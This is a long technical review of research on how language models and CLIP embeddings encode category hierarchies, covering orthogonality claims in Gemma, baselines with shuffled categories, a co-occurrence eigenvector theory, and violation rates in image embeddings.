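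The right angle would not be a good measure here. Suppose that in an exact tree, the vector for bird is the sum of an animal component and a bird component of equal length, and the vector for fish is built the same way. A parent estimated from fish alone then also contains the fish component. Its cosine with bird is 0.5, which correctly indicates a relation, but its cosine with the step from that parent to bird is −0.5, rather than the 0 of a right angle. Park and colleagues' closest comparison is the similarity between sibling concepts in their heatmap, since siblings share few words.

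The other comparison would run the same procedure on random nested categories of matched size, using the real vectors. Shuffling already does one version of this. As Park explains, it is equivalent to keeping the nesting and filling it with random words, so the child might be {dog, sandwich, running} and the parent might add France, scientist and diamond. But this breaks up the child categories along with the hierarchy. A better test would keep each child category whole and give it false siblings, for example by putting mammals, hammers and senators under one invented parent, and then repeat the 70% split. Words within each child category would still resemble one another. If the cosines stayed near 0 for these invented parents too, as they should for tight groups of similar size, the right angles would not depend on which categories belong together.

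### What the plots show

The dispute began with two-dimensional plots, which some readers doubted could settle anything. In Park and colleagues' best-known plot, mammal words lie in the upper right, other animal words to the right, and the rest of the vocabulary around the origin. A commenter on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* observed that mammal words help determine both the animal direction and the mammal direction, so they are bound to lie in the upper right. The same is true of the critics' version with nonsense words, and the commenter asked why anyone would expect that plot to look different.

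We can estimate what such a plot looks like when the vectors are pure noise. Suppose we take five random lists of 100 whitened vectors in 2,048 dimensions, treat all 500 vectors as the parent and the first list as the child, and use means as the concept vectors. The first list is then centred about 2.0 to the right of the origin and 4.0 above it, while the other four are centred about 2.0 to the right and 1.0 below. All other tokens are centred on the origin, and every group has a spread of about 1 in each direction. This roughly matches the published plot, and it happens because each word contributes to the average used to position it.

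The caption describes the plot as the plane that contains the vectors for animal and mammal, and the commenter first took those vectors to be the axes. The commenter then checked the code and found that the vertical axis appears to be the mammal vector with its animal component removed, so the axes are perpendicular by construction. The theorem makes the narrower prediction that the tip of the mammal vector lies directly above the tip of the animal vector. The commenter was right that mammal and animal are not perpendicular in the plot, and they shouldn't be, since the right angle is between animal and the step from animal to mammal.

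Another commenter, TomasD, wondered whether ChatGPT's nonsense lists were random enough and repeated the experiment with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random sets still formed simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories, and the two-dimensional pattern was less clear than in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. The post's author agreed that most words on the ChatGPT lists were things or organisms. Such words may well have something in common that is missing from the rest of Gemma's vocabulary, which includes word fragments and punctuation.

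The distance of the corners from the origin is more informative than their existence. The mean of 100 random whitened vectors has length √(2,048/100), or about 4.5. If the words' vectors have an average pairwise cosine of only 0.05, the length rises to about 11. The difference grows with the number of vectors, because averaging reduces the noise but not the shared direction. TomasD's smaller simplices are therefore evidence that Gemma's animal words resemble one another, even though the plots that started the argument would look much the same if they didn't.

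### Joy and sadness

Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, which would give joy words negative scores on the sadness direction. In their plot, their scores were instead spread around 0. They concluded that whitening makes even opposites look unrelated, and that this would rule out using one direction to steer a model both towards sadness and towards joy.

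Park objected that the plot used the directions for sadness and for emotions as a whole, so it contained no estimate of the joy vector. Using the critics' word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and the step from joy to sadness. The second figure is far from a right angle, but the theory doesn't predict a right angle here, because neither emotion is a kind of the other. If the sadness and joy vectors were unrelated and equal in length, the second cosine would be 0.71.

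The 0.22 is more interesting because it is positive and ten times the standard deviation for random directions. Joy and sadness words seem to have something in common, perhaps only that they name emotions. Some of the similarity could come from words that appear in both lists. The anger and disgust lists share "displeasure" and "disdain", for example, so the joy and sadness lists are worth checking too. If those two lists don't overlap, a positive similarity between siblings is what we would expect from a model with a general emotion component.

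According to a comment by *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*'s author, Park and colleagues also argued by email that joy and sadness shouldn't be opposites, because some contexts make both kinds of word more likely. This is reasonable, since a sentence that begins "She felt a sudden wave of" could continue with either. They explain that the two concepts are causally separable, meaning each can vary without the other. But the causal inner product puts causally separable concepts at right angles, so this explanation predicts a cosine of 0, not 0.22.

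The worry about steering is overstated. Subtracting the sadness vector from a context makes sadness words less likely, but when the sadness and joy vectors have a positive cosine, it also tends to make joy words slightly less likely. A researcher who wants to replace sadness with joy can instead add the joy vector minus the sadness vector, which raises the probability of joy words and lowers that of sadness words. Park and colleagues already use such differences for pairs like plant and animal. The researcher does lose the convenience of a single emotion vector whose negative represents the opposite emotion.

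### What the replies establish

Park accepted that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the second version of the paper added them. A critic who wrote *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* called the new shuffled controls much better. Neither side gave up its main claim, though. Park and colleagues still presented hierarchy as orthogonality in their ICLR talk in April 2025, with the shuffled comparison beside it, and the critics still called the results trivial in their conference abstract.

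Park and colleagues' held-out test is the best answer to the critics, because it doesn't involve right angles and shuffled vectors fail it. Words on a random list share nothing but the list, so knowing 70 of them doesn't help to place the other 30. If the concept vector is the mean of 70 random whitened vectors, held-out words should score 0, give or take about 0.18, whereas held-out words from real categories score close to 1. Gemma's unembeddings therefore contain information about WordNet's categories, and the claim that the geometry is trivial can't extend to this result.

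The critics' experiment would be stricter if it applied the held-out test to their nonsense lists. Lists of random tokens should fail. ChatGPT's lists of objects might pass to some degree, because "banjo" and "teacup" are both nouns for everyday things, and their scores would show how much of the result for real categories comes from such broad resemblances. If held-out birds scored far higher on the bird vector than held-out words from a nonsense list scored on that list's vector, Gemma would have to be storing something more specific than the difference between nouns for things and the rest of its vocabulary.

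## How word co-occurrence produces a hierarchical arrangement

In Gemma's unembeddings, words from the same WordNet category have something in common, and sibling categories such as mammal and bird have similar vectors. Nava and Wyart explain both facts without assuming that the model treats categories specially. They start by observing that words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. A model that learns from this co-occurrence will arrange the words by branch, and the broadest divisions will stand out most. They derive this for word2vec and then look for the same arrangement in Gemma 2B.

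### From counts to vectors

Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of nearby words consists of words i and j, and let Pᵢ be the overall frequency of word i. If writers scattered words at random, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The matrix M* measures the departure from this:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts and −2 when they never occur together. It approaches 2 when they occur together far more often than chance predicts.

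Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, showed why this matrix matters. Training word2vec raises the dot product between words that occur together and lowers it between words drawn at random. The researchers replaced its training objective with a polynomial that is close to it when dot products are small. They also used one vector per word (word2vec learns two) and chose weights that make every pair of words count equally. Training then amounts to fitting

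wᵢ · wⱼ ≈ M*ᵢⱼ

as well as the available dimensions allow. The best fit uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector assigns a number to every word in such a way that multiplying the whole list by M* only rescales it, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. An embedding with 200 dimensions keeps the 200 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each one supplies a coordinate of every word's vector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue.

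These simplifications reduce accuracy only slightly. With 10,000 words, 200 dimensions and two billion tokens of Wikipedia, ordinary word2vec solved 68.0% of a standard set of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", while the simplified model solved 65.1%. Vectors computed directly from M* solved 66.3%. Vectors computed from the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ, which word2vec would match exactly if it had enough dimensions, solved only 8.4%.

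Nava and Wyart compute their "word2vec" vectors directly from M* instead of training word2vec. The benchmark scores suggest that this is a fair substitute, but it means their word2vec results test a claim about the statistics of text more than one about learning.

### Co-occurrence and distance in WordNet

Nava and Wyart counted co-occurrences in the English Wikipedia of November 2023. They first deleted every word that WordNet doesn't list as a noun, then counted pairs up to 16 remaining words apart, giving closer pairs more weight. For each WordNet distance from 0 to 6 links, they sampled 5,000 pairs and averaged the entries of M*. The averages fell roughly exponentially, and they fitted the curve

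f(d) = 1.967 × exp(−1.235 d)

where d is the number of links. We can convert its values back into frequencies, since an entry m corresponds to words occurring together (2 + m)/(2 − m) times as often as chance predicts.

| Links apart | Example | f(d) | Frequency relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | 120 |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 |
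| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 |

The values describe a typical pair at each distance across WordNet, and the example words only illustrate the distances. A word and its parent typically occur together almost twice as often as chance predicts, but at four links almost nothing is left. (The high value at distance 0 reflects how often a word recurs once an article has used it.)

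Co-occurrence still fell with distance when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs of words whose lowest common ancestor was at the same depth. They controlled for depth because words that are close together also tend to have a more specific common ancestor, which could have explained the fall instead.

They began with 17,566 nouns that Gemma stores as single tokens and kept 11,735, each assigned to one WordNet sense. When this removed a category from the middle of a branch, they attached its descendants to the nearest remaining ancestor, so one link in their tree may span several in WordNet. Although each word is assigned one sense, its Wikipedia counts still include its other meanings. "Plant" is classified as an organism, for example, but its counts include sentences about factories.

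### Seven words

The organism taxonomy shows how dot products that fall with distance produce a hierarchy. Suppose the dot products between its seven words follow f(d) exactly. We assign 1 to bird, −1 to fish and 0 to the other five words. Multiplying this list by M* replaces each word's number with a weighted sum of all seven, where the weight is f of the distance between the two words. Bird gets f(0) − f(2), which is 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80, and fish gets −1.80. Each of the other five words is equally far from bird and fish, so the two terms cancel and it gets 0. Animal, for example, gets f(1) − f(1). The multiplication only rescales the list, so the list is an eigenvector of M* with eigenvalue 1.80, and it separates bird from fish. By symmetry, another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue separates flower from tree.

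Next, give plant the number 0.45, flower and tree 0.39 each, organism 0, and the three animal words the same numbers as their plant counterparts with minus signs. The sum for flower is

1.967 × 0.39 + 0.166 × 0.39 + 0.572 × 0.45 − 0.048 × 0.45 − 2 × 0.014 × 0.39 ≈ 1.06

which is 2.71 times its original 0.39. The other words work out the same way, so plants against animals is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.71. Its eigenvalue is larger because tree and plant add to flower's own contribution, while the animals are too far away to subtract much. In the bird–fish split, bird's only relative with a non-zero number is fish, which subtracts.

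| Eigenvalue | What the eigenvector does |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | gives all seven words the same sign |
| 2.71 | separates plants from animals |
| 1.80 | separates flower from tree |
| 1.80 | separates bird from fish |
| 1.73 | separates organism from the four leaf words |
| 1.20 and 1.06 | separate words from their own parents or children |

If the seven words were unrelated, all the eigenvalues would be 1.97. The evidence for a hierarchy is in the plant–animal split, whose eigenvalue is well above this because words on the same side resemble one another. The bird–fish split has an eigenvalue below 1.97. Any two distinct words would have such a split, so finding it in an embedding shows only that bird and fish have different vectors.

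The broader split, between plants and animals, gets much of its strength from including the words "plant" and "animal" themselves. If we keep only flower, tree, bird and fish, its eigenvalue is f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4), or 2.11, and its lead over the finer splits shrinks from 0.91 to 0.30. Words for intermediate categories link the words in each branch because they often occur beside the words below them in the tree. Sentences like "a robin is a bird" may be one reason they do.

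Nava and Wyart prove that the pattern holds for any regular tree, in which all nodes at the same level have the same number of children. Swapping two sibling branches of such a tree changes none of the distances, so the contributions cancel as they did for bird and fish. The leading eigenvalue of a split is always at least as large as that of any split below it, because the calculation for a taller branch includes the calculation for a shorter one. If we add a fourth level to the example, the fitted curve gives 3.36 for the top split, 2.71 for each of the two below it and 1.80 for each of the four at the bottom. In an irregular tree, the contributions cancel only approximately.

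The theory supports only some claims of hierarchy. Every word vector has the same squared length, f(0), so organism is no nearer the origin than bird. The distances between words follow the tree, but only weakly. Bird is 1.67 from animal, 1.90 from fish and 1.98 from flower. The four leaf words fit a tree metric exactly, but the path between the two branches of that tree is only 0.08 long.

### Sampled trees

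To test the prediction beyond one example, Nava and Wyart sampled binary trees from WordNet. Each tree had 15 words: a root, two children, four grandchildren and eight leaves. Only 21 root words had enough descendants, and they sampled up to 5,000 trees from each. For every tree, they compared the eigenvectors predicted by the fitted curve with those of the matrix of dot products between the actual vectors.

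They couldn't compare eigenvectors one by one. Flower–tree and bird–fish have the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two is an equally good eigenvector, and a little noise decides which mixture appears. They instead compared the space spanned by the top k predicted eigenvectors with the space spanned by the top k actual ones. If the columns of V and U are these two sets of eigenvectors, the alignment is

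g(k) = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖²

where the double bars mean the sum of the squares of all entries. It is 1 when the spaces coincide, and it averages k/15 for a random space. To summarise each tree, they added up g(k) − k/15 for k from 1 to 15. The total is 0 on average for random spaces and 7 for a perfect match.

The baselines were two kinds of shuffling. One reassigned vectors at random across the whole vocabulary, so "bird" might get the vector for "senator". The other, stricter one shuffled each tree's 15 vectors among that tree's positions, so "bird" might get the vector for "flower". Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma's whitened unembeddings aligned with the theory substantially better than either baseline. A curve that falls as a power of distance instead of exponentially gave similar results.

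Whitening was not essential. Gemma's unembeddings still scored well above both baselines when the researchers only subtracted the vocabulary's mean, whereas Park and colleagues' right angles disappeared without whitening. The researchers also gave Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B single words such as "Animal" and took the hidden states from the middle layer. The alignment was much weaker there, though still above the baselines. They did not search for the best layer or prompt, so the weaker result may reflect the prompt as much as the models.

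The sampling leaves some doubt about how general the result is. Most categories have more than two children, and their branches have unequal sizes, so a perfect binary tree is a selected part of a much messier graph. The thousands of trees under one root also reuse the same words, so they are far from independent. With trees of only seven words, the number of usable roots rose to 144, and most of them still did better than the stricter shuffle.

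Noise is another limitation, because the theory uses only the average co-occurrence at each distance, and individual pairs deviate from that average. Nava and Wyart cite a standard result that noise rotates an eigenspace by an angle whose sine is at most the size of the noise divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. In the seven-word tree, this gap is 0.76 for the plant–animal split, while the eigenvalue of the finer splits is only 0.07 above that of the eigenvector separating organism from the leaves. Moderate noise would therefore leave the plant–animal split recognisable but could thoroughly mix the eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues.

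Neither shuffle tests whether there are levels above the smallest groups. Suppose a 15-word tree has four families, each with one parent and two leaves. Similarities within each family follow the fitted curve, and no other words are related. The four leading eigenvectors then pick out the four families. The theory's top four eigenvectors lie mostly in the same space, because they also group words by family. The alignment at k = 4 would be about 0.8, against 0.27 for a random space, even though no family is related to any other. Shuffling breaks up the families, so this flat arrangement would easily score higher than the shuffled ones. As with the WordNet probes, a better baseline would move each family as a whole.

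The fitted curve gives some independent evidence of higher levels, because pairs three links apart belong to different families and still co-occur slightly more than chance predicts. However, this evidence comes from Wikipedia. The family-preserving shuffle would provide such evidence for Gemma.

### Right angles from the same curve

Nava and Wyart also used their theory to reproduce the near-right angles that Park and colleagues reported. Without a language model, they constructed artificial vectors whose dot products follow the fitted curve over the WordNet tree, and estimated category vectors by Park and colleagues' method, including the separate 70% samples. The cosines between parent vectors and parent-to-child steps clustered near 0, as they do for Gemma, but with somewhat more spread. Held-out members of a category also scored higher on its vector than random words did.

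In the seven-word example, the near-right angle again comes from averaging over a list that includes bird. If the category vector for animal is the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish", its cosine with the step to bird is −0.04, so the angle is close to a right angle but not exactly one, even though the example has no noise. If we use the vector for the word "animal" alone, the cosine is −0.60.

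This result weakens the case that right angles in Gemma reflect the steering requirement from which Park and colleagues derived them, because vectors built from a co-occurrence curve show the same pattern even though they have no output to steer. But it is only weak evidence for the co-occurrence theory, because shared word lists alone can produce the pattern, and the control with random parents doesn't rule that out.

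The eigenspace test is better evidence because it uses one vector per word, so shared word lists can't affect it. Random vectors score at chance because nothing makes them separate plants from animals along an axis. The theory also predicts which splits should come first, using a two-parameter curve that Nava and Wyart fitted to Wikipedia rather than a probe fitted to the embedding.

### Broad distinctions first

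The idea that learning picks up broad categories before narrow ones is older than language models. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived it for a network that learns the properties of things. Given an item, such as a canary, the network lists what the item has and does. It has two layers of weights and is linear, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix.

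Take a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Singular value decomposition breaks this table of items and properties into independent patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. The pattern common to all four items has strength √7, or 2.65. The animal–plant contrast has strength √3, or 1.73, and the canary–salmon and oak–rose contrasts have strength 1. Saxe and colleagues showed that when the weights start near zero, the network learns a pattern of strength s in a time of roughly

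t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the overall speed of learning and ε is the small starting strength. Apart from the logarithm, the network learns the animal–plant contrast 1.73 times as fast as the contrast between canary and salmon. A network with a single layer of weights learns all the patterns at about the same time, so the order depends on depth as well as on the data.

Nava and Wyart use the same mathematics, with a table of word pairs instead of a table of properties. Karkada and colleagues found that their simplified word2vec also learns the eigenvectors of its word-pair table one at a time, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. But this order applies to eigenvectors for the whole vocabulary, while Nava and Wyart's splits are eigenvectors for the few words of a single tree. For Wikipedia, the top three eigenvectors of the whole vocabulary correspond to biography, government and geography,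 so a model may learn all three before it learns much about plants and animals.

Saxe and colleagues also found exceptions to the rule that networks learn broad distinctions before narrow ones. The broad distinction is the strongest if members of different broad groups are unrelated. But if narrower groups within a broad one have opposing properties, so that their similarity is negative, the narrower distinction can be stronger, and the network then learns it first. This may help explain why Orhan and colleagues found that the size of a WordNet category did not predict when a language model learned it, since size alone doesn't determine how strong a distinction is in the data.

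This kind of network reproduces whatever pattern of similarity the data contain, with no bias towards trees. When Saxe and colleagues trained it on data generated from separate clusters, rings, grids and orderings, it learned each arrangement. It also learned attributes that cut across a taxonomy, such as male and female, which apply to both animals and plants.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) examines the names of the months. How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the time between them, and December is as close to January as June is to July. The eigenvectors of the co-occurrence matrix are therefore waves around the calendar, and the first two place the months on a circle. The paper finds this circle in word embeddings and in large language models. The same learning rule gives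 months a different shape from organisms because month names co-occur in a different pattern from organism names.

When the researchers deleted every sentence in which two months occur together, the months still formed a circle in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions. Many other words vary with the season, and their co-occurrence with each month is enough to put the months in order. Co-occurrence with words such as "feathers" and "fins" might likewise determine where birds and fish sit in a hierarchy. The experiment would be worth repeating on a taxonomy, deleting every sentence that contains both a word and its hypernym, to show how much the hierarchy depends on sentences that state the is-a relation explicitly.

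### From word2vec to language models

The extension from word2vec to Gemma is based on resemblance. Nava and Wyart acknowledge that they have no theory of how training shapes a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models. There are partial theories, however. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses models trained to predict the next token and finds that their word and context vectors approach the singular value decomposition of a table recording which tokens follow which contexts. Broad concepts again have larger singular values and emerge earlier.

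That table becomes very sparse when contexts are long, because almost every long passage occurs only once and has a single next token. Two passages about colours may then have no next token in common, so the table alone doesn't show that they are similar. *Beyond Co-occurence* studies this case in a controlled setting where every input has a different answer. The model's representations still cluster by shared attributes early in training. Shared next tokens can't produce those clusters, so co-occurrence can't be the whole explanation for every model.

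Gemma's match with the theory doesn't show that co-occurrence causes the hierarchy. The fitted curve depends only on WordNet distance, so any process that makes words less similar as they get farther apart in WordNet would produce much the same eigenvectors. A model that learned biological facts and arranged organisms accordingly would also match the theory. Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at pairs of words for which co-occurrence and taxonomy disagree. For example, "whale" probably occurs more often near "shark" than near "bat", though whales and bats are both mammals. If Gemma's dot products follow the co-occurrence counts for individual pairs better than they follow WordNet distance, that would be evidence for the co-occurrence theory that the average curve can't provide. A more direct test would be to train small language models on text with altered co-occurrence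 and check whether the hierarchy changes to match.

On the present evidence, the hierarchy in these embeddings reflects how people write. People use "robin" near "bird" partly because they know that robins are birds, so the vectors carry taxonomic information that a model could use. But we can't infer from the arrangement that training built a mechanism for storing or reasoning about categories, because factorising a table of word counts gives a similar arrangement without one.

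## Category hierarchies in image embeddings before and after training

Images may follow a taxonomy to some extent before any model is trained, because a photograph of a dog looks somewhat like a photograph of a wolf. The word "dog" looks no more like "wolf" than like "lamp", so a model can learn which of these words are related only from how people use them. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much of the hierarchy in CLIP's image embeddings is already in the pixels, and proposed an explanation of how CLIP's text embeddings acquire their hierarchy.

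### Counting misplaced categories

Their test takes one category, such as animal, and finds its cosine with each of its descendants. The lowest of these cosines is the threshold. A category on another branch is a violation if its cosine with animal is at least as high as the threshold:

violation percentage = 100 × (number of violations) / (number of categories on other branches)

Suppose animal has a cosine of 0.8 with bird and 0.6 with fish. The threshold is the lower value, 0.6. If animal's cosines with plant, flower and tree are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, only tree exceeds the threshold, so the percentage of violations is 33%. The calculation excludes organism because it is an ancestor of animal. On real embeddings, the researchers ignored roughly the least similar 5% of descendants so that one unusual member of a large category couldn't set the threshold.

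Unrelated vectors score worse than 50%. If a category has three descendants and all the cosines are random, an outsider has a 75% chance of being a violation, because it is one unless its cosine is the lowest of the four.

### Pixels, an untrained network and CLIP

Nguyen and colleagues used ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, which belong to 1,000 categories, and took the more general categories from WordNet. They represented each category by the average of its photographs' vectors, so the vector for dog is the average over photographs of every kind of dog, including labradors. They computed these averages from the embeddings of CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder, from those of the same encoder before training, and from the pixel values (150,528 numbers per photograph). For the baseline, they moved the lowest-level categories to random places in the tree and recomputed the averages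 for the more general categories.

| Vectors | Violations | Violations with a shuffled hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| Untrained ViT-L/14 | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| Trained CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.95% | 32.9% |
| Random (Gaussian) vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

These are averages over 375 categories, each with about 1,350 categories on other branches. On average, a category therefore has about 40 violations in trained CLIP and about 376 in the untrained encoder. The untrained encoder does clearly better than its baseline, but its hierarchy is rough.

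The untrained network also does no better than the pixels, which suggests that the architecture contributes little. A network with random weights still tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so resemblances between the photographs carry over to its outputs. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) reports that similarity among the inputs can make even two random networks look alike.

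The result holds across several networks. In six untrained image encoders, including a convolutional one, violations ranged from 27.6% to 29.6%, compared with 56.6% to 59.5% for shuffled hierarchies. Other trained models, including SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP2, showed the same pattern as CLIP. Weighting child categories equally in their parent's average, regardless of how many photographs each has, changed CLIP's score only slightly, to 3.9%, compared with 34.5% for shuffled hierarchies.

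Nguyen and colleagues also replaced ImageNet and WordNet with CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs with its own taxonomy. Trained CLIP scored 3.8% on it, compared with 41.2% when shuffled. The untrained encoder scored 33.6%, compared with 66.3% when shuffled. Every category in this test is a kind of bird, so the match with a taxonomy doesn't come only from telling animals from vehicles.

### Shared photographs and shared categories

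The overlap effect can be very large when a parent vector averages the embeddings of its descendants' photographs. Nguyen and colleagues measured it by replacing every photograph's embedding with random numbers. When the same random vectors went into both parent and child, violations fell to 1.19%, lower than with trained CLIP.

This happens because a parent made from n equally large, unrelated leaf categories has a cosine of about 1/√n with each of them. With 100 leaves, the cosine is 0.1. Cosines between unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions are typically only about 0.036, so few leaves outside the parent reach the threshold.

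To remove the effect, the researchers split each leaf category's photographs in half. They computed the parent from one half and compared it with descendants and outsiders computed from the other.

| Vectors | Same photographs | Separate halves |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 25.8% | 26.6% |
| Untrained ViT-L/14 | 27.2% | 28.0% |
| Trained CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.76% | 2.76% |
| Random vectors | 1.19% | 76.0% |

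Sharing photographs therefore explains less than one percentage point of any result for real images. The earlier table also uses separate halves. (It gives 2.95% for CLIP where this one gives 2.76%, a discrepancy too small to matter.)

But the split leaves another kind of overlap. The vector for animal might be averaged from one half of the bird and fish photographs, and the vector for bird from the other half of the bird photographs. The two averages share no photographs, but both include birds. If bird photographs have similar embeddings, the animal vector will resemble the bird vector whatever else is averaged into it. A vector averaged from bird and hammer photographs would resemble the bird vector for the same reason.

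The shuffled hierarchy keeps this overlap because the researchers recompute the parents from their new descendants. That makes it the right baseline, and it probably explains why trained CLIP scores 32.9% on a shuffled tree when random vectors score about 76%. As a rough estimate, averaging could account for 43 of the 73 points between random vectors and trained CLIP, because those 43 remain when the taxonomy is shuffled. The other 30 depend on having the right taxonomy. For raw pixels, 25 points remain after shuffling and 24 depend on the right taxonomy.

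Even those 30 points don't require a hierarchy with many levels. As in the tests on words, tightly clustered but unrelated families of birds, fish, flowers and trees would have no violations, even under a taxonomy that paired birds with flowers. Shuffling individual species would still raise the score, because it would break up the families. So trained CLIP's low scores for very general categories are not evidence that it relates the families to one another.

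The bird taxonomy provides limited evidence of hierarchy in CLIP's embeddings. Shuffling the species within CUB-200 raises violations from 3.8% to 41.2%. If CLIP had learned only to group birds together, the shuffling would make no difference, so there must be finer groups among the birds. This comparison doesn't test whether birds as a whole are closer to mammals than to furniture.

### What related photographs have in common

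The pixels' score of 26.5% must come from how the photographs look. Moving a single photograph sideways by one pixel can considerably change its pixel-by-pixel distance from other photographs. An average over more than a thousand photographs is more stable, but it blurs most outlines, probably leaving a rough map of which colours tend to appear where in the frame.

Backgrounds could account for much of such a map. Fish are often surrounded by blue water, and many birds by sky or leaves. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that image classifiers can recognise the nine broad classes in ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet, from the background alone. But backgrounds don't always follow the taxonomy. Whales also appear against blue water, so a pixel average may place them near fish, although WordNet groups them with dogs and bats.

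Trained models can also use the background as a cue. *Noise or Signal* also found that classifiers make mistakes when the background comes from a different class than the object. CLIP's low violation rate could therefore come partly from learned associations between animals and their surroundings. Researchers could check this by giving every photograph a background from a randomly chosen class and repeating the measurement on pixels, the untrained encoder and trained CLIP. They could similarly test the effect of colour by converting the photographs to grey.

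*Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) provides older evidence that visual similarity and taxonomy are related. It studied the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images. Brust and Denzler measured the visual similarity of two classes by comparing every test image in one with every test image in the other, then checked whether classes that looked alike were also close in WordNet. The two kinds of similarity were correlated, and WordNet predicted visual similarity better than knowing only whether two classes were the same or different. The paper also gives counterexamples, such as orchids and sunflowers, which are close in WordNet because both are flowers but don't look much alike.

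This is weaker support for a hierarchy in raw pixels than it might seem, because one of the five measures of visual similarity that Brust and Denzler averaged was how often trained networks confused two classes. The five measures also disagreed about which classes look alike. Their average rank correlation was only 0.17, compared with 0.89 for five measures of closeness in WordNet. How well photographs follow the taxonomy may therefore depend a good deal on how visual similarity is measured.

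### What training adds

Training reduces CLIP's violations of the real hierarchy from 27.9% to 2.95%, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it strengthens a hierarchy already present in the images. But violations of the shuffled hierarchy also fall, from 56.8% to 32.9%, probably because training makes photographs in the same category more alike, which reduces violations under any taxonomy. The gap between the real and shuffled hierarchies hardly changes, from 28.9 points before training to 30.0 after.

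Subtraction puts the trained model at a disadvantage because its shuffled score is 32.9%, so its gap can't exceed 32.9 points. As a ratio, violations fall from about half of the shuffled value to less than a tenth, which looks like a large improvement, but neither the difference nor the ratio distinguishes tighter categories from better-placed ones. A better measure would use only the lowest-level categories and test whether labrador is closer to corgi than to teapot. No category would then be part of another, and clustering methods build their trees from the same comparison.

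Training may also replace the structure in the pixels rather than strengthen it. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. They broke each model's similarities between photographs into 50 dimensions, such as one with high values for animals or for food, and measured how consistently each recurred in the other models. Human raters judged that 80% of the most widely shared dimensions grouped photographs at least partly by what they showed. Raw pixels and untrained networks had almost none of the shared dimensions.

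So the features that separate animals from furniture in a trained model may have little to do with the colours that roughly separate them in the pixels. The method in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* could help test this by removing the part of a network's similarities that can be predicted from similarities among its inputs, here the pixels. If CLIP's violations stayed low after this, most of the hierarchy would have come from training. According to the paper, however, the two kinds of similarity may not simply add up, especially in deeper layers.

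### Text embeddings

Nguyen and colleagues computed each category's text vector from phrases that name the category, not by averaging over its descendants, so overlap between sets of descendants can't lower the violation rate. Two trained text encoders had few violations at every depth of the taxonomy, while an untrained one had many.

The untrained text encoder is a control for repeated words in category names, such as "dog" in "hunting dog", because it receives the same words as the trained one. Its high violation rate shows that repeated words alone are not enough to produce the hierarchy. The difference from images makes sense, because an untrained text encoder represents words by random vectors, so "dog" is no more likely to be near "wolf" than near "lamp".

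### From captions to a hierarchy of words

Nguyen and colleagues propose an explanation based on how people write captions. A photograph of a labrador may have the caption "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so the photographs captioned "dog" include labradors, corgis and other breeds. CLIP's training pulls the vector for a caption towards the vectors for its photographs. The vector for "dog" therefore ends up near the average of the dog photographs, and the vector for "animal" near the average of a larger set that contains them.

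To prove a version of this, the researchers hold the image embeddings fixed and adjust each word's vector directly, without a text encoder. They also drop CLIP's requirement that every vector have length 1 and penalise long vectors instead, a form of regularisation. With a simplified, linear training objective, the part that involves the vector a for one word is

−a · s + (λ/2) ‖a‖²

Here s adds up the embeddings of the photographs captioned with that word and subtracts a small share of all the others, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The expression is smallest when a = s/λ, which works out as

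a = c × (average of the word's photographs − ξ × average of all photographs)

The factor c is positive, so it doesn't affect cosines. The number ξ is larger for words that appear in fewer captions. Apart from the subtracted term, the word vectors are copies of the image averages and are arranged the same way.

The theorem also assumes that the captions for a general word cover everything below it equally, and that each category's image vector is exactly the average of its leaves. Under these conditions, a word's violation percentage is, with high probability, no higher than the image percentage for the same category once near-violations count too. A near-violation is an outsider whose cosine falls short of the threshold by no more than

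τ = 8D/ρ

where D limits how far the subtracted term and the variation among photographs can move a vector, and ρ is the length of the shortest category vector. The guarantee applies only if D is less than a quarter of ρ.

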